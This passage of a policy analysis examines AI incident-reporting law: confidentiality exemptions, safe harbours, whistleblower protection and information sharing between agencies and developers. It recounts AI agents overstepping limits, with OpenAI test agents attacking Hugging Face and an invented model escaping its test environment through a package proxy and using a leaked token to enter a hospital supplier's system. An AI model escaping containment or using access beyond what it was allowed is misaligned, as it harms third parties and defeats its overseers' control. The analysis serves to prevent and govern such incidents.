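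In California, SB 53 exempts from disclosure "a report of a critical safety incident" that a developer submits under the law. If the break-in injured nobody and created no catastrophic risk, it probably isn't such an incident. The journalist could then argue that the exemption doesn't cover a voluntary report about it, which would leave the company with only California's general protection for trade secrets. The state would therefore protect the reports companies must file more strongly than near-miss reports, which it receives only if companies volunteer them. The legislature could fix this by exempting any report that a developer submits in good faith, whether or not the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

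### Blanket exemptions and candour

A blanket exemption would hide the manager's date just because it is in the same report as the scoring code, even though the date may be the report's most important fact for judging how the company behaved. This is the main objection to blanket exemptions. Companies could even put damaging facts into a protected report so they could cite the exemption whenever someone asked the agency about them.

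Supporters reply that a company has to decide what to write long before anyone knows what a judge will release. The Argus Leader litigation supports them. The first ruling came in 2012 and the Supreme Court's in 2019, after a two-day trial and two appeals. When the Department of Agriculture lost at trial, it declined to appeal, and a trade association had to take over the case to protect the shops' figures.

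A company may also lose because the agency prepares its case badly. *Court opinions issued Aug. 5, 2022* (Blutstein, 2022) reports that a judge rejected the department's claim that Exemption 4 covered records about meat and poultry plants early in the COVID-19 pandemic, because the department had offered no admissible evidence. Such cases give lawyers good reason to remove sensitive details from a voluntary report, or to advise against sending one.

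This argument is strong, but it was stronger before 2019, when companies had to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm. Exemption 4 now protects most of what a developer would legitimately want to keep from rivals, and the Boeing case shows that it can do so even after hundreds of deaths. A blanket exemption would mostly add certainty, along with secrecy for facts with little commercial value.

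There is also little evidence that exemptions lead companies to share more. The 35 business associations that want to renew the 2015 Act argue that how quickly companies share information depends on the legal certainty it provides. They may be right, but their members benefit from the protection. The Act's two lapses offer a better test. If companies shared much less during those periods and resumed afterwards, that would support the associations. OpenAI published its technical report without a special exemption, which is some evidence against their argument, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Many companies probably fear lawsuits more than a journalist's request, and only safe harbours or limits on how the information is used can address that fear.

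A time limit on confidentiality would give companies most of the certainty they need while keeping less from the public. A law could completely exempt the first notice and all updates from disclosure while an investigation continues. These documents are the most likely to contain mistakes and details of unpatched flaws, and officials need companies to be frank in them. The ordinary FOIA rules would apply after a fixed period, perhaps a year from the final report. The company could still protect its scoring code under Exemption 4, but not the manager's date. Because the law would state the time limit from the start, a company would find it harder to claim under *Monsanto* that the government had broken a promise.

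The law should also state that the exemption covers the submitted document, not the facts in it. Under the PCII statute, agencies and private parties can already obtain the same information independently. Without such a clause, a company might argue that telling CAISSI about an event prevents anyone else from investigating it. Congress and agency inspectors general should also be able to read the exempt reports, so someone outside the agency can check whether it acted on them.

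### Leaks and theft

Exempting submitted information from public records requests does not protect it from hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The law strictly limited who could see those files. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but warned the companies that the hackers might have had access to it. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' results before publication. According to the commission, traders used the results to make more than $4 million. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs CAISI.

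A central collection of AI incident reports would be an attractive target for spy agencies. They could use it to find every major developer's weak points and steal model weights, which are worth far more than the reports.

Insiders at the agency could also leak trade secrets. The Trade Secrets Act discourages this, but once a secret is widely known, the company may lose its trade-secret protection for good. The agency may never identify a careful leaker.

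An agency can best protect confidential information by holding less of it. It rarely needs scoring code or model weights to warn other companies, so the report could describe the problem in general terms and leave the technical details in an annex that officials read at the company. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA does not cover documents that an agency could have obtained from a private organisation but never did. Officials who view the annex without taking a copy may therefore have no record of it to release. Their notes would still be government records, however, and the company could later change or lose the original. The agency should keep a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it.

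For the reports it does hold, the agency should use a separate encrypted system, limit access to named staff and log each time someone opens a file. SB 53 partly does this by requiring California's emergency office to restrict reports on the internal use of frontier models to staff who specifically need them, and to protect the reports from unauthorised access. The law leaves the choice of technical measures to the office, which has far less experience than the NSA of defending against foreign intelligence services.

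Deleting old reports also reduces what a thief can take, but the Federal Records Act allows US agencies to destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. If an agency promises in a confidentiality agreement to delete a company's logs after 90 days, it needs a schedule that permits this, and it should get one before the first incident. If the agency receives a FOIA request for the logs, it must also keep them until the request and any lawsuit are over.

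Even with these precautions, some reports will probably leak. An agency should promise to tell a company within a day or two if someone may have accessed its files, so that the company can change passwords, fix the flaws described in the report and warn others who have the same weakness. Several of the laws and bills above require developers to report their own breaches within days, so developers can reasonably expect the same speed from the agencies that hold their secrets.

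## Protecting companies and employees who report

Confidentiality rules keep an incident report from competitors and journalists, but not from the agency that receives it. A regulator could use a candid report as evidence that the company was careless, and so could a plaintiff who obtained it in a lawsuit. A company may therefore report very little even if it trusts the agency to keep its secrets.

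### The FTC and Senate inquiries

OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face breach included the warning signs the company had missed since late May. In early September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the breach, Axios reported. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

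According to Axios, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the company's candour did not prompt it, but candour could still affect the outcome. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it might compare a developer's public claims about safety with what the developer's staff knew at the time. An honest internal timeline would help both the FTC and a Senate committee, which can subpoena documents and question executives in public.

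In October, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to expect enforcement. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said the force would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he also expected developers to notify the government of problems and pointed to product-liability law as one way to hold them accountable. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton on AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

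In the same interview, Clayton called for candid dialogue between companies and the government. Each position is defensible, but a company's lawyers will notice that the officials who want its evidence have also promised to enforce the law against it. The News International reports that legal experts expect product-liability and anti-hacking laws to be difficult to apply because legislators did not write them with AI models in mind. This uncertainty does little to reassure a company whose report could supply the facts for the first test case.

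Fear of liability also affects what companies write down. An article from the AI Incident Database says many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws without calling them "incidents", and suggests that product liability may make collecting incidents even harder. An agency should therefore describe the behaviour it wants reported rather than rely on companies' labels.

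Companies can't easily solve the problem by writing their reports differently, because a log complete enough for an engineer to reproduce a failure may also let a plaintiff prove it happened. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that incident reports can inform liability assessments and that legal proceedings may require verifiable forensic evidence.

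### When silence costs less than reporting

A simple calculation shows the problem. All the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in fines, lawsuits and legal fees. If the developer hides the incident and someone discovers it, the cost is $6 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding it has an expected cost of 30% × $6 million, or $1.8 million. The developer can therefore expect to save $3.2 million by staying silent, even though the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

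A company that cares only about money will report an incident when the cost of reporting is lower than the chance of being caught hiding it multiplied by the cost of being caught. Governments can change any of these three numbers.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | 30% × $6 million = $1.8 million | Silence |
| Halve the exposure of companies that report | $2.5 million | $1.8 million | Silence |
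| Cut their exposure to $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.8 million | Reporting |
| Triple the cost of concealment | $5 million | 30% × $18 million = $5.4 million | Reporting |
| Raise the chance of discovery to 90% | $5 million | 90% × $6 million = $5.4 million | Reporting |
| Change all three moderately | $3 million | 40% × $8 million = $3.2 million | Reporting |

If only one number changes, it has to change drastically. The cost of concealment would have to exceed about $16.7 million, or the chance of discovery would have to exceed 83%. The last row is more realistic because it combines some leniency with a higher penalty and better detection.

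Very high penalties for concealment give a company that has missed the reporting deadline more reason to stay silent, because reporting late would trigger the penalty. Legislators can avoid this by setting a much lower penalty for late but voluntary reports than for incidents that someone else uncovers.

The calculation leaves out motives such as reputation and conscience. Developers disclosed most of the agent incidents of 2026 without a clear legal duty to do so, though in some cases they could no longer have kept the incident secret. The Reuters story *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published by CNA, notes that disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found it.

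### The task force's recommendation of November 2026

In October, the task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. A month later, it recommended leniency. News reports differ on who would benefit, partly because some rely on an official statement and others on an unnamed official.

The task force met on November 12 and issued its statement the next day. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force encouraged agencies not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. This leniency would last at least 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes the task force's view that earlier standards for regulatory action after cyber incidents "may be outdated", and that strict enforcement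 could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing".

Bloomberg's account relies on an administration official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was closed to the public. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News summarised it in Arabic in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. According to that summary, the task force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. Semafor had published details of the meeting earlier.

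The official statement therefore describes relief for victims of AI-powered attacks, while Bloomberg presents it as an incentive for companies that build AI. The Reuters story, which cites an administration statement, supports the narrower reading because it separates reporting by developers from reporting by victims. It reports that Emil Michael described progress on standards for developers to report safety incidents, and that the group discussed how critical-infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

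On the narrower reading, Hugging Face would benefit and OpenAI might not. OpenAI could argue that it was a victim too, since its agents also attacked its own network. But a regulator might reasonably refuse relief to a company for an attack by its own software. Developers shouldn't rely on the recommendation until an agency puts the terms in writing.

Even a generous version of this protection would leave much of the risk in place. The task force can advise federal agencies, but its advice doesn't bind state attorneys general, courts or Congress. Suppose $2 million of the $5 million in the example comes from federal penalties and the rest from private lawsuits. If agencies waived every penalty, reporting would still cost the company $3 million, compared with $1.8 million for staying silent.

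FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson belongs to the task force and attended the meeting, according to Shorouk News. His involvement may make the FTC more receptive, but it doesn't commit the agency to ending its investigation. The control milestones the White House announced on December 3, as CNA reported them, include no promise about liability.

The 12-month limit also leaves it unclear whether leniency applies if a company reports in the eleventh month and the agency opens a case in the thirteenth. An agency should tie leniency to the date of the report, so that a company can tell before reporting whether it is within the limit.

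Uren supports the short-term relief because it would be perverse to punish victims for security settings that were appropriate a year earlier. But he wants policy to push organisations to adapt, for example by giving them more leeway to experiment with AI for defence. His point about outdated standards applies less well to developers, because a company that removes a model's safeguards for a hacking test knows more about the danger than the hospital or bank the model might attack.

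### Aviation's non-punitive reporting

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has since received more than two million reports.

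The system gives reporters two kinds of protection. NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report, and FAA rules bar the agency from using the report in enforcement. This is a use restriction. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will waive the fine or suspension on these conditions, which amount to a safe harbour:

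- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Most reporters are individuals, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, so the FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and other certified companies is a closer model for AI developers. Under it, a company can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation promptly after finding it and before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately, and carries out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts.

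EU Regulation 376/2014 shows that leniency can work alongside a legal duty to report. Pilots, engineers and other listed staff must report certain events within 72 hours, and their organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they learned about only from the report, although national criminal law takes priority. Employers may not penalise staff or contractors for reporting, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

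GovAI similarly recommends piloting safe harbours for AI to encourage candid, early reports, together with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and checks on whether companies fix the failures. Without those investigations and checks, a company could file a report, receive protection and change nothing.

The comparison with pilots is less reassuring because AI developers differ from them in three ways. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model or the test could identify the company. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while an AI developer may suffer little from an incident that harms someone else. Finally, the FAA can ground an airline that misuses the agency's leniency, whereas US developers need no licence to train a model.

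The choice of agency may be easier to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a main design question. CAISSI resembles NASA here because it cannot fine developers. However, companies may not trust CAISSI to keep reports from enforcement agencies while its staff also report informally to a White House office.

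### Terms for a safe harbour

A federal pilot programme for AI developers could borrow most of its terms from the FAA's programme for companies. It would need a reporting deadline, because protecting late reports would encourage companies to wait and see whether anyone noticed. A deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred would match the one proposed earlier for the first notice. The company would also have to report before an agency, victim or journalist raised the matter, unless it hadn't known it was involved.

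That exception would cover OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, which the company made a day after discovering its own role. OpenAI would not qualify for the Medicare breach, because it took a month to tell Australia.

The company should continue to cooperate fully after the first notice. It would preserve its logs, let investigators question staff, correct its earlier statements and carry out an agreed fix. It would lose the protection if it withheld a relevant record, but should not lose it for an honest mistake in an early notice.

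The exclusion for recklessness is the hardest term to write. A company is negligent if it misses a risk that a careful company would have noticed, and reckless if it knows of a serious risk and carries on anyway. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face breach suggests that it was negligent at worst, so it would probably keep its protection. If investigators found that an executive had understood the warnings and ordered the tests to continue, OpenAI should lose that protection.

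Deliberate concealment needs its own exclusion, and the company should have to prove that it reported in full. Otherwise, an agency would have to prove what was missing from records the company controls.

A safe harbour should not limit victims' claims. Hugging Face did not agree to waive its claims when OpenAI reported the incident, and it would be unfair for a government to waive them on its behalf. Companies that report would still face some of the legal exposure that discourages reporting. CIRCIA's compromise, which keeps the report itself out of civil lawsuits but not the records behind it, would suit AI incidents too.

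An agency acting alone can start such a pilot only for penalties it controls. Congress would have to act to bind the FTC and other independent agencies permanently, or to stop states from using a report that a developer sent to the federal government. The simplest first step would be for each federal agency that might penalise a developer to issue a written policy with the same terms and deadline.

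### The objection that leniency rewards negligence

ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes ordinary liability as a "stick" that deters companies from causing harm and compensates their victims. It describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies receive in return for measures such as outside audits and transparency. In principle, immunity encourages them to be fully open about their practices. One objection is that it also weakens deterrence, because a developer that knows it can escape punishment by confessing has less reason to spend money on prevention.

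There is a strong case against giving developers complete immunity for incidents they report. A developer could skip an expensive safeguard and report any resulting incident on time. Competitors that paid for the safeguard would be worse off, and the people harmed would have no one to sue.

A narrower safe harbour would address much of this concern. The developer would avoid a government penalty for an error that the government might never have discovered, but it would still have to compensate victims and pay for repairs. It would get no protection for a risk that it knowingly ignored. It could also lose the safe harbour if it repeated the same failure, much as the FAA's waiver requires five years without a violation. In the illustrative example, the developer had only a 30% chance of paying the penalty anyway, so the penalty deterred less than its size suggested.

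Some negligent companies would still escape fines they deserved. This is acceptable only if the reports prevent enough further harm, and there is little direct evidence on that for AI. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so the gains are not all due to non-punitive reporting.

A pilot should therefore track the share of incidents that victims or researchers discover before the developer reports them. This is a better test of whether the pilot works than the number of reports, which could rise because of more incidents or more trivial reports. If the share doesn't fall within two years, the government should end the leniency and put its effort into detection.

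### Employees and nondisclosure agreements

Employees who might report an incident can make it riskier for a company to stay silent. Suppose that ten employees know about the incident in the example, and that each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. The overall chance of discovery then rises from 30% to about 58%, and the expected cost of silence rises from $1.8 million to about $3.5 million. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $3 million would then make reporting cheaper than silence.

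Most of these employees will have signed a nondisclosure agreement. In 2024, former OpenAI employees revealed that they could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. OpenAI later said it would not enforce those terms. Several laws override such agreements for disclosures to the authorities, but each covers different people and kinds of disclosure.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Effect on a nondisclosure agreement |
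|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, special protection | "Covered employees", who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The developer may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 | The employer may not bar the disclosure, but there is an exception for rules that protect trade secrets |
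| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees, and individual contractors and consultants | A suspected violation of the law, in confidence, to an official or a lawyer | No liability under trade-secret law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | No liability for breaking a secrecy clause, if the person reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach |
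| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and substantial and specific dangers | The agreement could not waive these rights |

SB 53 created the most specific protection now in force in the United States. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the law's provision that any employee can report a developer for failing to disclose a critical safety incident, making misleading safety statements or breaking its own published safety framework. Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief the board on disclosures every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, SB 53 and the general law can shift the burden of proof to the employer.

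One gap is that the definition of a covered employee is unclear. It might include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. An employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could be unprotected if they report a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

A covered employee must also show reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, the same high threshold that limits SB 53's reporting duty. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. These limits make little sense for an employee who has to estimate the damage before it happens, though they might suit companies' duty to file reports.

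Employees can use the internal channel in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. An employee who sends a sincere anonymous report based on weak evidence could therefore have no claim if the company discovers who they are and retaliates. The state labour commissioner can fine an employer $10,000 for a violation. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, although a successful lawsuit could cost it more.

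An OpenAI engineer might have wanted to warn California in late May 2026 that test agents were reaching the internet. The agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, and the engineer would have struggled to show a risk of 50 deaths. If OpenAI's published safety framework had promised to keep such tests isolated, the engineer could have reported a breach of the framework. Without that promise, the engineer might have had no clear protection.

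The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they give an official a confidential log. This covers much of what California's trade-secret exception leaves unprotected. The Act also allows disclosure in a court filing under seal. Employers that do not mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

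The immunity has limits that matter for AI incidents. The employee must be reporting or investigating a suspected violation of the law, and much dangerous model behaviour isn't illegal. The Act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or foreign officials, and it doesn't prevent dismissal. It also doesn't expressly bar a lawsuit for breach of contract, although US courts often refuse to enforce an agreement that would hide illegal conduct from the authorities.

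Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and employees can also report to the AI Office. The Directive makes a qualifying disclosure of trade secrets lawful, and no employment contract can waive its protections. Employees can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It is less certain how much the Directive would help an engineer in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer, because national courts in Europe would first have to decide whether their own country's law applies.

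The Directive still requires a suspected breach of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover a developer's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so the OpenAI engineer would have a much better case. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, later go to court, and seek reinstatement and double back pay. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. Both bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the reporting bills.

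### Contractors and outside evaluators

Frontier developers often hire contractors to attack their models in tests and to judge whether safeguards work. SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect these contractors only if a court decides that they are really employees. LawAI thinks this might be possible for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial danger to the public even when no law has been broken.

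Outside evaluation firms have even less protection. A developer can retaliate by canceling a firm's contract, withdrawing access to its models or warning other developers not to hire the firm. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, either for reporting or for helping a government investigation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only to individuals, so it could protect a researcher who takes a log to an official, but not the researcher's employer. Grassley's bill covers individual contractors but doesn't clearly cover an evaluation firm or its staff.

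The EU Directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it also protects companies connected with the person who reports. It treats blacklisting and cancelling a contract early as possible retaliation. An evaluation firm in Europe could therefore challenge a developer that cancelled its contract early after one of the firm's researchers reported a breach of the AI Act.

This gap will matter more in 2027, once the signatories of the White House Accord have hired their external auditors. An auditor that depends on a developer for fees and access has good reason not to upset it. Until the law changes, each audit contract should let the auditor and its staff report control incidents and serious dangers to a named agency, despite any nondisclosure clause. It should also require a developer that ends the contract early to give that agency a written explanation.

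## Sharing incident information with agencies, competitors and other countries

An incident report can prevent the next incident only if it reaches people who can act on it. If a flaw lets one developer's agent escape a test environment, other companies may have the same flaw, and the next victim may be a hospital or a foreign government. Those companies and potential victims need to know how the agent escaped and how to block that route, but they seldom need to know how the developer trained it.

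Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what would most improve AI security (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). The respondents ranked information and incident sharing second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, but sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because a sharing channel takes a lot of work to set up and is worthless if companies don't use it.

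### Editing a warning

Suppose that an invented developer, Northfield, sends CAISSI this notice:

> On 4 March, our unreleased model Heron-3 left its test environment during a coding evaluation that rewards it for tests passed per second. It got out through an unknown flaw in the Palisade package proxy, found a login token in a build log and opened the order system of Marlow Hospital Supplies. Priya Nair's team stopped the run three hours after the first alert. Making the proxy read-only and removing tokens from logs blocked the same route when we replayed it.

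A package proxy is a server that fetches software for machines with no direct internet access. Other developers could receive this version:

> During a coding evaluation, an AI agent left its test environment through a package proxy. It found a login token in a build log and used it to enter another company's system. Companies that run agents behind a package proxy should make the proxy read-only, remove tokens from logs and search the last 90 days of proxy records for unexplained connections. The first two steps blocked the route in a replay.

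The edited version leaves out the developer, the model, the victim and the employee. It also omits the scoring rule, which a rival could copy, and the three-hour delay, which would interest a plaintiff but wouldn't help anyone secure a proxy. It keeps the failure and the fix, and replaces the exact date with a 90-day window so readers know how far back to search.

The product name is the hardest detail to handle. Publishing it would help attackers, but without it, readers can't tell whether they use the affected software. CAISSI could notify Palisade's maker immediately, give the name privately to large users, and add it to the general warning once a fix is available.

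Technical traces can also reveal the developer, since an internet address in a victim's log may be registered in its name. Replacing each address with a hash hides very little, because the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. Anyone with an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for a match. It is safer for a trusted body to collect the traces and compare them with each developer's records.

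Northfield should write both versions, because it knows which details are secret, and CAISSI should check that the edited version is still useful. Intelligence agencies do something similar with a "tear line". The text below the line leaves out sources and methods, so officials can share it more widely than the rest. If developers put an edited warning below a tear line in their first notice, the agency could forward it within minutes.

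### Consent and handling labels

Under originator consent, anyone who receives information needs the supplier's permission to pass it on. This reassures companies, but it also lets a company block a warning about its own failure and causes delay when the company can't be reached. Northfield could instead consent in advance to the release of anything below the tear line and decide case by case on the rest. The agency should be able to override a refusal when people are in danger, as long as it tells the company what it shared and with whom.

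Cybersecurity teams already use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely a message may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard.

| Label | Who may read it | Use in the Northfield case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The full notice, for named CAISSI staff |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Details of the flaw, for Palisade's maker |
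| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | The product name and workaround, for cloud providers |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The edited warning, for developers and testing firms |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The warning with the product name, once a fix is out |

The labels have no legal force of their own. According to FIRST's standard, they don't affect freedom-of-information laws, so an agency still needs a statutory exemption to withhold a TLP:RED notice from a journalist. The labels also control only who may read a message. A rival that receives a TLP:GREEN warning could use it to plan a product without breaking the label's rules, so companies need a separate agreement on permitted uses.

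### Between agencies

Warnings can get stuck inside the federal government. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force does not include CISA, which experts said could hamper its work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. The task force has one subcommittee for coordinating with those companies and another for incident reporting and response, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), but CISA has the everyday contacts with power companies and hospitals. Any reporting process Emil Michael designs should therefore send the text below the tear line to CISA automatically.

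CISA also gained a new way to reach these companies in July 2026, when it established ANCHOR-CI, the successor to CIPAC. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of councils for government and industry, with an initial term of two years. The councils could discuss lessons from past incidents, but urgent warnings shouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

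States also need a way to share incident reports with the federal government. SB 53 lets California do this for critical safety incidents. When sharing these reports, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

"Strongly consider" gives the developer less protection than a right of consent. Officials can weigh the risk to a trade secret and still send the report. The clause doesn't require them to tell the developer, remove anything from the report or limit what the recipient does with it. That flexibility helps in an emergency, but it means Northfield could lose control of its scoring rule without knowing. Because the state's public-records exemption doesn't cover the federal copy, California should send the edited warning first, and the full report only if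 a federal agency explains why it needs more.

The clause also covers whistleblower reports from employees under SB 53, but it doesn't require officials to consider the risk to the employee. An account of a meeting that four people attended could identify its author even with the name removed. Officials should edit these reports at least as carefully as they edit company reports.

New York and Illinois will start receiving similar reports in January 2027, but the clause doesn't name other states as recipients. California could argue that an anonymised warning isn't a "report" and send it to New York and Illinois. A written agreement among the three states would be more reliable.

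### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between developers is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The six companies are piloting it among themselves, and may share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks, or poisoned training data that could make a model unsafe.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share the likely attackers, their methods and technical traces.
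- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information, which a TLP label can't do. The nine permitted uses include improving safeguards, testing models, planning incident response and finding flaws in a company's own systems, all for safety or security purposes.

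The channel would be useful for Northfield's warning, which describes a flaw and an autonomous agent. It is less suited to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, because the threats category covers attacks on frontier models and in that case the models were the attackers. Hugging Face also wasn't part of the pilot, so it couldn't have used the channel to ask whose agents were in its systems. The members could fix these gaps by adding control incidents as a fourth category and accepting enquiries from victims.

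The Forum says shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies in the first year. It gives no examples, and it has an interest in showing that voluntary sharing works. Counts of the warnings sent and of the members that changed something in response would be better evidence and wouldn't reveal any secrets. The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

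### Small groups, rivals and free riders

Removing the sender's name from a warning does little to hide its identity in a group of six companies. Each recipient knows that it didn't send the warning, so even a random guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. If the warning mentions a type of test that only two of the other companies run, the chance rises to one in two. Adding cloud providers and testing firms to the group helps only if the incident could plausibly have happened to them.

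The Forum could hold warnings until it has several similar ones and then combine them. That would suit a quarterly review of lessons, but it's too slow for a flaw that agents are exploiting now. For urgent warnings, companies should assume that their rivals will guess the source, and rely on the limits on how recipients may use the information. A recipient that knows the source can also call the engineers who fixed the problem.

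Limits on use are hard to enforce, though. A rival that read Northfield's full notice might learn that rewarding speed encourages agents to take shortcuts, and skip an expensive experiment. The Forum allows shared information to inform "safety-specific" model development, which may involve the same engineers who make models more capable. Northfield would struggle to prove that a rival's new training method came from its notice. Companies can reduce the risk by sending detailed reports to a small security team that doesn't design models and gives its colleagues only the fix.

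Some members may also take warnings without offering any. A company that shares a failure bears the legal and commercial risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. Excluding companies that don't contribute would leave their users and potential victims exposed. It would be better to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed technical discussions for companies that take part fully. Each member could also sign a quarterly statement that it has shared every qualifying incident or had none. That would be fair to smaller developers, which may have little to report, and would make it riskier to hide an incident.

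### The proposed AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan proposed a broader group, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in many industries already exchange information about cyber threats through an ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for creating the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

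In the last clear public update, in February 2026, senior CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when the centre would be ready, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Developers shouldn't include the centre in their incident plans until it has members, staff and rules.

### Competition law

Under US antitrust law, competitors may exchange information, but exchanging prices, costs or product plans can count as collusion. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes,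 but still forbids them to fix prices or exchange customer lists and competitive plans.

This exemption will lapse with the rest of the Act on December 11 unless Congress extends it. Congress had not agreed on another stopgap measure when it returned on November 30, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal, but it would leave companies relying on ordinary antitrust law and the 2014 statement. Like the Act's other protections, the exemption is a poor fit for control incidents that involve no break-in.

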